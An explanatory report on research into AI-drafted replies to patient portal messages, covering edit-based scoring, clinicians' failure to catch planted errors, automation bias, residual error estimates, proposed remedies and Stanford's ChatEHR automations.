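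Finally, the clinicians estimated how much editing the drafts needed but did not edit them, and nobody timed them. In the live trials that Guo and colleagues reviewed, clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Most of those trials used older models, but the clinicians in them were also about to send the messages to real patients, which may make people more critical than a survey does.

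### How Dartmouth counted edits

Seegmiller and colleagues, who presented their work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing it. They counted the changes the clinician would have had to make to turn the draft into that reply, and did not ask anyone whether the draft was good.

The researchers used 146,000 exchanges between primary care patients and clinicians at a rural health system from 2020 to 2024, about 144,000 of them for training. The scores come from three smaller sets: 300 replies that clinicians had sent through the portal, 300 that paid clinicians wrote with ample time, and 100 replies to partly synthetic messages, which the researchers could release publicly. With each message, the models received a summary of the patient's problems, recent visits and medications.

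The researchers call their measure edit-F1. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for each one's content in the draft. It sorts the results into three groups:

- **Matches:** content the clinician would not have to rewrite to express the same meaning.
- **Additions:** sentences in the clinician's reply that have no match in the draft.
- **Deletions:** sentences left over in the draft once the matches have been removed.

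Two statements can match even if their wording differs. For example, "I'm sorry you've been feeling nauseous" matches a clinician's "I'm sorry to hear about your new symptoms." But a general invitation to ask questions is too vague to match a clinician's offer to help with problems getting a medicine. A small language model decides what matches, and it agreed with human annotators on 96% of 50 test cases.

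Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep. Edit-F1 combines the two:

edit-F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

Suppose a clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has nine, and they share two points. The clinician would have to add two sentences and delete seven. Recall is 2/4 (0.50), precision is 2/9 (0.22), and edit-F1 is 4/13 (0.31).

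Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing, which would be 31% here. The reduction is relative to deleting all nine sentences of the draft and writing four new ones, which takes 13 steps. The two matching sentences save four of those steps. A clinician who dislikes a draft would normally start from a blank reply and write four sentences. Compared with that, editing the draft saves writing two sentences but requires deleting seven.

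Whether the draft saves time therefore depends on how long it takes to read a sentence, decide to delete it, and delete it. In the example, the draft saves time only if this takes less than two-sevenths (29%) of the time needed to write a sentence. In general, the limit is the number of matches divided by the number of deletions, which is 25% at a precision of 0.20 and less than 8% at a precision of 0.07.

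Other evidence suggests that deletions are common and that reading drafts adds time. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors corrected AI answers to patients' questions. Of 84 corrections, 63 deleted redundant details, 43 added something and 27 fixed incorrect or ambiguous content (one correction could do several of these). One doctor described the answers as "a maze of information". According to TechTarget, the New York audit-log researchers estimated that reading a draft as well as the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone.

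Edit-F1 also weights all edits equally, so removing a pleasantry counts as much as removing a wrong dose. But the study of physicians' edits summarised by Xi found that the time physicians spend depends on the kind of edit.

### Scores for models and for colleagues

The small models in the next table are Llama 3, Aloe (a medical version of Llama 3) and Qwen3. The scores shown for them are averages across the three. Each has about eight billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. For privacy reasons, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS (an open OpenAI model) only on the 100 partly synthetic messages.

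| Source of the draft | Compared with | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, unadapted | Replies sent in practice | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Small models, fine-tuned | Replies sent in practice | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Small models, unadapted | Synthetic set | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Small models, adapted by theme | Synthetic set | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS, unadapted | Synthetic set | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
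| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unadapted | Synthetic set | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unadapted | Synthetic set | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the themes | Synthetic set | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | Synthetic set (40 messages) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A clinician would have deleted about 94% of the text drafted by the unadapted small models, judging by the replies clinicians had actually sent. Fine-tuning on the 144,000 past exchanges more than doubled precision but lowered recall from 0.29 to 0.18. The fine-tuned models wrote shorter drafts that left out some useful content.

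The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models further with a method they call TADPOLE. For each of the eight themes they had identified in good replies, such as empathy or a backup plan, other models wrote one version of a reply with more of that theme and one with less. The training taught the small models to prefer the version with more. TADPOLE gave the best balance on the synthetic set, but on the replies sent in practice it did no better than fine-tuning alone.

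The paper reports that adapting models by theme produced a relative gain of 33%, from a low base. The average score rose from 0.10 to 0.14 on the paid clinicians' replies and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the synthetic set. For the three larger models, adaptation meant adding the list of themes to the prompt. The researchers write that this improved all three, but Claude's edit-F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.22. Claude improved only on a looser version of the score, which checks whether the draft covers the same themes as the clinician's reply.

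Dartmouth's announcement goes further than the paper. It attributes a 26% reduction in editing to adapting AI to how individual physicians communicate, but the researchers trained on the pooled replies of many clinicians and recommended individual adaptation as a next step. The 26% figure matches Gemini's score with the themes in its prompt, and Gemini already scored 0.23 without them. Co-author Tim Burdick, a family physician, suggests in the announcement that better drafts could save a clinician an hour or two a day. The researchers did not time anyone, and the announcement lists editing time as future work.

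Burdick also guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. None of the models came close to that, as even the best had a precision of 0.20, which means clinicians would delete about 80% of its draft. By the same measure, they would delete about 74% of a reply written by a colleague.

### Questions the drafts did not ask

Drafts from the unadapted small models rarely included questions for the patient. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of them, compared with 36% of the clinicians' replies, and questions about medication appeared in 5%, compared with 30%. The drafts were much more likely than the clinicians' replies to include a medical assessment (89%, compared with 34%) and to propose a plan (82%, compared with 19%).

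A patient who mentions a new symptom may leave out the detail needed to decide what to do next. The announcement describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The announcement says the physician "replaced" the draft's advice, but the study compared drafts with replies written separately. The hospital did not allow the researchers to use their models on live messages.

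The clinicians' figure of 36% is an average over three very different sets. Symptom questions appeared in 79% of the replies in the synthetic set, 23% of those that paid clinicians wrote for real messages, and 5% of those that clinicians had sent in practice. The paid clinicians wrote what they would say with unlimited time, on a form with a separate box for each theme, including symptom questions. Busy clinicians may ask fewer questions because they lack time, or because they phone the patient or book an appointment instead. The models' drafts therefore contain far fewer questions than replies clinicians write under ideal conditions, but ordinary written replies also contain few.

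On the synthetic set, asking the models for questions and listing the themes in the prompt raised the score for including a symptom question when the clinician did from 0.16 to 0.71 for Gemini and from 0.49 to 0.87 for Claude. Some of this gain was to be expected, since the prompt listed the same themes as the clinicians' form. A draft also gets credit for any question about symptoms, so one that asks about fever gets full marks even if the clinician asked about pregnancy.

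### How much clinicians differ

Three clinicians, one primary care physician and two nurses, answered the same 40 messages from the synthetic set. Seegmiller and colleagues then treated each clinician's replies as drafts for the other two. The average edit-F1 was 0.24, so a perfect score of 1 is an unrealistic standard. Gemini scored 0.26, which means a colleague's reply would have needed about as much editing as Gemini's draft.

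Gemini's drafts and colleagues' replies needed similar amounts of editing overall, but of different kinds. Gemini's drafts covered more of what the clinician wanted to write (43%, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply) and also contained more that the clinician would delete.

Two reasonable replies to the same message can differ widely, as one of the published examples shows. A patient with seasonal allergies wrote that over-the-counter medicines weren't helping enough and asked for something stronger or an appointment. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped in the past. Another asked six questions, including whether the patient had a fever or was short of breath, then told the patient to book an appointment and to call the triage nurses if the symptoms got worse.

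By a rough count, the first reply has two sentences, the second has eight, and they share one point. Edit-F1 is 0.20 whichever reply is the draft, but an editor has to write seven sentences to turn the short reply into the long one, and delete seven and write one to turn the long reply into the short one.

The clinicians differed in judgment as well as style. Some told the researchers that backup plans burden patients more than they help, although the list of what a good reply should contain includes them. The clinicians were more consistent about treatment, and for 93% of the messages none of the three proposed any. They preferred to ask questions first, so the unadapted models' tendency to propose a plan looks more like a fault than a matter of taste.

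The baseline of 0.24 comes from only three people and 40 messages. The paper also prints it beneath the results for real messages, although no second clinician answered those. The small models' score of 0.15 on replies sent in practice may therefore be far below what a colleague would achieve or fairly close to it.

Clinicians also vary in how much they edit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of visit notes that AI had drafted from recorded conversations, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. In New York, support staff preferred more empathetic drafts than physicians did, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*. A hospital's average amount of editing may therefore reflect its mix of staff as much as its drafting tool.

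### Acceptable drafts and similar drafts

The Mayo clinicians read a finished draft and judged how much editing it needed, so many different replies to the same message could score well. The Dartmouth program checked whether the draft contained what one particular clinician had written, a test that most acceptable replies fail. If the first clinician in the allergy example had received the second one's reply as a draft, they might well have sent it unchanged. That would have counted as no editing on the Mayo scale, but Edit-F1 would still have been 0.20.

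The Mayo systems also searched two databases to answer questions about cancer treatment, while the Dartmouth models answered general primary care questions from a short summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have scored higher at Dartmouth with records like those at Mayo, but the clinicians' score suggests that better information would not bring its score close to 1.

Most studies of whether drafts are useful have used something like the Mayo approach. Hu and colleagues report that researchers often ask clinicians whether they could send a draft directly, use it as a starting point or use it to improve their own reply. This approach suits a hospital that wants to know whether its staff would accept the drafts, but reading a draft influences the clinician's judgment. A clinician who had planned to ask about pregnancy may forget after reading a fluent paragraph about diet, then rate the draft as needing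 no editing. The Dartmouth method avoids this because the clinician writes without seeing the draft, but it penalises a draft for including useful advice that the clinician left out.

A third option is to compare the draft with the message the clinician sends, as Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did at Groningen. They used two standard scores for shared words, one for how much of the draft remained in the final message and one for how much of the final message came from the draft. This measures how clinicians responsible for the reply really edit drafts. However, the draft influences the final message, so a high overlap can mean either that the draft was good or that the clinician barely read it.

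Researchers could separate these effects by having the same clinicians answer randomly chosen messages from a draft and the rest from scratch. If replies that began as drafts closely resemble the drafts, while replies written from scratch do not, the drafts are changing what clinicians tell patients. Independent reviewers would still have to judge whether the change is an improvement.

Neither of the 2026 studies measured safety. A draft could match nine of a clinician's ten sentences but, in the tenth, tell the patient to take a medicine twice a day instead of once. Its edit-F1 would be 0.90, far above any score in the Dartmouth study. On the Mayo scale, a clinician who noticed the mistake might record minor editing, because the correction takes one word, and a clinician who missed it would record no editing.

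The larger models in both studies date from 2025, and the small ones from 2024 and 2025. All are at least a generation behind the best models of December 2026. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like the advice to fast before a PSA test, and clinicians might rate their drafts higher. Edit-F1 will probably improve less, because even a more capable model can't determine which of several good replies a particular clinician would write.

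A hospital could raise the score by training a model on each clinician's past replies, as Seegmiller and colleagues recommend, but the model would also learn the clinician's omissions. Only 3% of the replies clinicians sent in practice included a backup plan, so drafts that closely imitated them would almost never include instructions for what to do if symptoms got worse.

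## What reviewing clinicians miss: experiments with faulty drafts

Researchers who plant errors in drafts know what a careful reviewer should catch, which they can't learn from logs or editing scores. Biro and colleagues did this in the experiment mentioned earlier (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), and physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. The study was small, but research on other medical tasks also suggests that people overlook a machine's mistakes.

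### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues recruited 20 practising physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts answering common portal messages, then "sent" the replies in a simulation. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelled medicine name
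- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per faulty draft must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital's logs would record those replies as edited, and a manager could mistake the edits for proof of careful review.

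In a survey afterwards, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance, and 16 said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. PcMED Project also reports that 14 considered the drafts accurate. Fifteen believed the drafts were safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a reply with an error. Clinicians' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a drafting tool is safe.

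The two-thirds figure is rough because it comes from only 20 people and four errors, and it gives a misspelling the same weight as a missed emergency. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. Physicians may also read more carefully when a real patient is waiting. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, probably a much higher share than in a real in-basket, and frequent errors give reviewers more reason to stay alert. Because Biro and colleagues chose the errors, the result depends less on the age of the model than most other results in this field do.

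### GPT-4 drafts for cancer patients

An earlier study, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023, gave physicians GPT-4's drafts unaltered. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had GPT-4 invent 100 cases, each with a cancer patient's situation and a question about symptoms. An oncologist edited the cases to make them realistic, and GPT-4 separately drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each physician handled 26 cases, which gave 156 assessments of the drafts.

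Mass General Brigham, the hospital's parent organisation, announced that 58% of the GPT-4 messages were acceptable without editing and that 7% were unsafe if unedited. The 7% is a share of the physicians' 156 assessments, not of the drafts. Physicians saw a risk of severe harm in 11 assessments and a risk of death in one. Two physicians assessed each of 56 cases and one assessed each of the other 44, so the 11 assessments could concern between six and 11 drafts. The count also includes only the risks that a physician noticed.

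Most of the harmful drafts got the urgency of the situation wrong or didn't make it clear to the patient, and fewer were harmful because of wrong medical facts. Urgency was also the problem in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts that Biro and colleagues used, and in the Mayo Clinic reply to the patient at risk of urinary retention.

Editing changed the drafts very little. The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories, such as education or an instruction to come in. In these categories, the edited replies differed clearly from the physicians' own replies but not significantly from the drafts. The drafts contained more education, self-care advice and contingency plans than the physicians' own replies. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in for an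 evaluation or to explain what the clinician would do next.

The physicians also agreed more on content when they started from drafts. Their average kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.10, barely above chance, when they wrote their own replies. Chen and colleagues see a benefit in this consistency, but they also suspect that physicians adopted the model's assessment instead of expressing their own. Both interpretations are reasonable. Consistency helps patients when the draft is right, but when a draft underestimates an emergency, two physicians who would have disagreed without it may now make the same mistake, which makes a second opinion much less useful.

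The main text of the study does not report how many dangerous passages survived editing, so it gives an estimate of how often drafts are dangerous but not of how often reviewers miss the danger. The Biro simulation provides that second estimate.

Later models write better drafts, but the newer studies do not provide an updated figure to replace the 7%. Cao and colleagues, for example, stated that their comparison had not established clinical safety. In a 2024 pilot at UC Davis, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 AI-drafted notes of their own visits and found errors that risked serious harm in 5.3% of them. Writing visit notes is too different from writing patient messages for the drop from 7% to 5.3% to show progress.

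### Why reviewers miss errors

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) points out that a hurried human reply often looks hurried, with missing words or an unanswered question, while a model's output is fluent whether or not it is correct. A reader who uses the quality of the writing to decide how closely to check each draft will therefore focus on the wrong ones.

Omissions are harder still to catch. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, explains that the reviewer has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present. Every sentence in a reply about stomach viruses could be true. To find the mistake, the physician has to work out from the mother's message what the reply should contain, which is most of the work of writing it. Omissions were also the most common type of error in the UC Davis pilot,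 affecting 18% of notes, while invented content affected 11.5%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammogram cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. They apparently took the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be as large in ordinary screening.

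The clearest measurements of automation bias also come from mammography. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated the suspicion of cancer in 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Before rating each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

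| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The error rate was far higher than in clinical use and no patient depended on the readings, so the percentages show that readers can be misled, but not how often this happens in a normal clinic. The differences between the rows matter for the in-basket because a nurse or an assistant is often the first to see a draft. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do.

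In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent. Physicians may therefore be no more easily misled by AI systems than by colleagues. If so, the problem is starting from somebody else's finished answer, and it would remain if a junior colleague drafted the replies instead of a model.

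People also defer more when checking takes more effort, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, but a clinician checking a sentence about a dose has to open the chart and find the prescription. The Mayo Clinic's estimate of time saved accounted for the time spent reading the draft but not the time spent on this check. The pressure that makes a hospital want drafts also makes its staff less likely to check them.

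Finally, reviewers become less watchful when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have happened to their physicians, since most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of errors. Reviewers may also lose skill over time. At four Polish endoscopy centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI detection and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a clinician who has spent a year approving drafts may find it harder to notice what a draft leaves out.

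### The residual error

How many faulty replies reach patients depends on both the model and the reviewer:

residual error = draft error rate × miss rate

The residual error rate is the draft error rate (the share of drafts that are faulty) multiplied by the miss rate (the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer passes without correcting the fault). With the 7% draft error rate from Boston and the two-thirds miss rate from the Biro simulation, it is 0.07 × 0.667, or about 4.7%. Of 1,000 drafts, 70 would be dangerous, reviewers would correct about 23 of those, and about 47 would reach patients.

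This result is only an illustration. The 7% comes from cancer specialists' opinions of GPT-4's drafts, while the two-thirds comes from primary care physicians who reviewed different drafts with different kinds of error. No hospital has been shown to send dangerous replies at this rate, and at many hospitals clinicians base their replies on only a minority of the drafts. The formula is useful mainly because it separates how often drafts are dangerous from how often reviewers miss the danger. Hospitals tend to merge the two when they say that a human checks everything.

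It also shows why a better model may help less than expected. In the next table, the better model makes half as many errors.

| Scenario | Draft error rate | Miss rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, typical reviewer | 7% | 67% | 4.7% |
| Better model, same miss rate | 3.5% | 67% | 2.3% |
| Better model, higher miss rate | 3.5% | 83% | 2.9% |
| Original model, careful reviewer | 7% | 10% | 0.7% |
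| Better model, careful reviewer who relaxes | 3.5% | 25% | 0.9% |

The miss rate can rise even if reviewers pay as much attention as before, so a higher rate doesn't prove that they have become complacent. Suppose that half of the original 70 errors are easy to see and reviewers miss 50% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers miss 83%. The overall miss rate is 67%. If the better model eliminates only the easy errors, the miss rate rises to 83%.

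The last two rows matter most for hospitals whose review works well. Reviewers who already miss two-thirds of errors can't get much worse. They turn a 7% error rate in the drafts into 4.7% after review, so a model that cuts errors by more than a third will reduce the residual error even if they stop checking altogether. But if a better model leads a careful reviewer to miss 25% of errors instead of 10%, patients receive more faulty replies than they did with the worse model.

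The formula omits errors that reviewers introduce. If they introduced an error into 1% of the good drafts, the residual error in the first row would rise from 4.7% to 5.6%. Clinicians can also reject good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Giving physicians the final say did not combine the strengths of both in that trial. However, the physicians worked from written cases that included all the relevant facts, which portal messages seldom do.

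### Reviews that removed most errors

Human review sometimes works very well. O´Kane and colleagues credit it with reducing the share of dictated notes that contained a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes from two US health systems. A professional medical transcriptionist corrected the software's text for each note, and the physician who had dictated the note then read and signed it.

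| Stage | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%. The physicians let through about half of the errors that reached them, which is not far from the two-thirds in the Biro simulation. However, their task was harder than the transcriptionists' because the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors.

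The transcriptionists had several advantages over a nurse with a full in-basket. They could check the text against a recording of the physician. Correcting text was their job, so they did not have to fit it in between patients. They also had good reason to keep looking, because the software made an average of 38 errors of all kinds per note. Many of these looked wrong on the page, such as "layman will try therapy" for "lamotrigine therapy". A model that confuses two drugs will usually spell both correctly, which makes the error harder to notice.

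Even with these advantages, some omissions remained in the signed notes. One physician dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, to be taken every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the physician signed a note with instructions to take the drug every four hours. Across all the notes, missing words made up 34.7% of the software's errors and 40.5% of the errors left in the signed versions.

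The physicians signed a median of 23 hours after the transcription came back, when they may have remembered little of what they had dictated. In-basket reviewers are in an even weaker position, because they can check a date or a dose against the chart but have no recording of the correct reply.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent success. The study randomly assigned nine general cardiologists to assess patients from old records with or without AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of the 107 patients was assessed once with AMIE and once without. Heart specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4%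 of the unassisted ones.

The cardiologists reported a probable clinically significant hallucination, meaning invented content, in 6.5% of AMIE's cases, counting only those they noticed. But they had the patients' original heart tracings and scans, while AMIE had only the written reports, so they could check doubtful statements against evidence the model had never seen. They could also question AMIE in a chat. When AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that the report did not mention, a cardiologist asked about it, and AMIE withdrew the claim in its next answer. Clinicians reviewing a draft in the in-basket normally have neither independent evidence nor a way to ask how the model reached its conclusion.

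A trial in real consultations also found less imitation than the Boston study. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether a program could distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's help from those of physicians who had not. The program did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the model. The result is at least reassuring, but these physicians wrote their own notes after a consultation, whereas clinicians answering in-basket messages start with the model's text already in the reply box.

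### Remedies tested on reviewers

Links to sources are the most obvious remedy because they make checking easier. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested them with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it uses. For this test, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from Meta. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

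The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In the cases where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the passages supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought that at least one passage supported it kept theirs in only eight of 23 (34.8%). Many physicians did not distinguish between a passage about the right disease and one that proved the answer.

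These numbers are small, and the 95% interval for the 34.8% runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomize which wrong answers came with convincing passages, so some questions may have been confusing enough to mislead both the model and the physician. The study does show that physicians don't always check an answer properly when it comes with a link. But without a group that saw CORA's answers without citations, it can't show whether the links made physicians more trusting.

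For patient messages, a link to the chart might work better than a link to a textbook. If a draft states that the patient takes 20 mg of a drug, the reviewer can check that dose against the linked prescription. But a link can only support or contradict what the draft says. If a reply omits the blood clot, it has no statement about the clot to link, and a page full of well-sourced statements could make the reply look more thorough than it is.

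A more detailed display may not change what people do either. The interface in *PaperTrail* (2026) broke a model's answers about scientific papers into separate claims and compared each with evidence from the papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. The paper attributes this to time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface. The participants were not clinicians, but clinicians are unlikely to have more time.

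The form of an explanation also seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms in radiology. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. But reasoning takes longer to read than a list, and a nurse answering dozens of messages may skip it.

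Faulty suggestions can also mislead physicians trained in AI. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for three of the cases, and this group reasoned significantly less well. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

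An easier change would be to ask clinicians for their judgment before showing them the draft. In the CORA study, physicians who had recorded a correct answer before receiving wrong advice kept it 64.6% of the time, while those in the Biro simulation, who saw the drafts from the start, caught only about a third of the errors. The comparison favors the first group because it includes only physicians who knew the right answer. Still, a clinician could choose between "emergency", "appointment" and "advice only" in a few seconds before the draft appears, and the software could then warn them if the draft recommended something less urgent. This warning would address the type of error that caused most of the harmful drafts in Boston, without requiring the reviewer to notice a missing sentence.

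Hospitals could also measure their own miss rate by planting test errors in live drafts, much as Biro and colleagues did in a simulation. The software would insert a known error into a small share of drafts and block the reply if a clinician tried to send it uncorrected. If clinicians missed 20 of 60 planted errors, the hospital's miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 20% and 45%. The test would have to include omissions, such as a deleted instruction to go to the emergency department, because these are harder to catch than errors in the text. It might also keep reviewers alert, since they would know that some drafts contained planted errors. The block would have to be completely reliable, and clinicians would need to see the correct reply immediately to avoid delaying an answer to a real patient.

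## Agents with wider access to the record: Stanford, Duke and Epic

Stanford and Duke have built systems that search a patient's whole chart for many jobs, from finding candidates for hospice care to writing discharge summaries. A clinician reviewing this work has far more to check than one reviewing a portal draft, which involves one message and one reply. Both systems are designed only to read the record. Researchers have tested agents that place orders in simulated records, and Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its software in 2027.

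### Stanford's seven automations

Stanford's ChatEHR puts a patient's full record into a model's input. If the record is too long for the model, the software splits it and processes the parts in parallel. Clinicians can ask questions about the record in a chat window inside Epic, under their own login. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes the platform as having read access to patient data.

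Stanford also runs automations, which run a fixed prompt on fixed types of data for a whole group of patients. These are closer to the fixed packets described earlier than to agents, because staff decide in advance what the model will read. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports seven automations in routine use and 1,075 people trained to use the chat window. By July 2026 the chat window had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a page that Stanford updates.

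| Automation | What the model produces | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a unit for less sick patients | About 30 likely candidates from 150 charts | Case management staff |
| Inpatient hospice | 10 to 40 possible candidates from 600 charts | A clinician, who agrees or disagrees |
| Surgical co-management | Surgical patients who may also need a hospital physician | A clinician, who agrees or disagrees |
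| Surgical infections | Patients who may have had an infection after surgery | A trained reviewer, who decides whether they did |
| Orthopaedic referrals | Key data from referral documents | Referral staff |
| Billing holds | A review of accounts under a letter of agreement | Billing staff |
| Transplant donor offers (early 2026) or contact-centre referrals (August 2026) | Prepared offers or sorted referrals | The transplant team or contact-centre staff |

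Stanford describes a person judging each flagged case for hospice, co-management and infections. In the other rows, the last column lists the staff who would normally use the output, who may not check it against the chart. The last row has two entries because the two lists of automations differ slightly.

In terms of write access, most of these automations only propose actions. If nobody acts on the list of hospice candidates, nothing happens to the patients on it. But when the model leaves a patient off the list, that decision takes effect immediately. The transfer automation saves staff from reading roughly 120 charts a day, so nobody checks whether those patients were in fact suitable. The same is true of at least 560 of the 600 patients in the hospice automation.

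Clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of hospice flags and 77.9% of co-management flags. These figures measure precision, not how many suitable patients the model missed. Even if a reviewer read 300 unflagged hospice charts and found no suitable patient, the model could still be missing about six patients per 600 screened, which is a lot when it flags only 10 to 40. Stanford may still find more hospice candidates than before, since few hospitals have the staff to read 600 charts a day.

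The infection automation produces outcome labels, using a design similar to the one the Mayo researchers recommended for recurrence. The model flags many possible infections, and a trained reviewer decides which are real. Stanford's target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of the flags, yet the lab reports 40% less chart review. The reviewers keep false positives out of the labels as long as they keep reading carefully after rejecting most of the charts they see.

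Some of Stanford's estimates of time saved are hard to reconcile. Shah and colleagues estimate that the transfer automation saves roughly four hours a day for 120 charts, or two minutes per chart. According to the lab's page, the same review takes 5 to 20 minutes per chart, which would be 10 to 40 hours for 120 charts.

### Monitoring a system in daily use

For each automation, Stanford keeps a set of test cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on. The team reruns the set whenever a model changes, and retrieves some of the patients' data again to detect failures in the data feed. It also adds clinicians' verdicts from daily use to the test set.

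This last step keeps the set current but could also add errors to it. Clinicians give those verdicts after seeing the model's answer, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that they will sometimes agree with a wrong one. The error would then become part of the standard for judging the next model. Verdicts from clinicians who had not seen the model's answer would be safer to add.

The chat window is harder to monitor because users can ask anything. Shah and colleagues sampled 719 summaries from September to December 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare them with the charts. Gemini found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary: 0.73 hallucinations, for which it found no support in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, which contradicted the record. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

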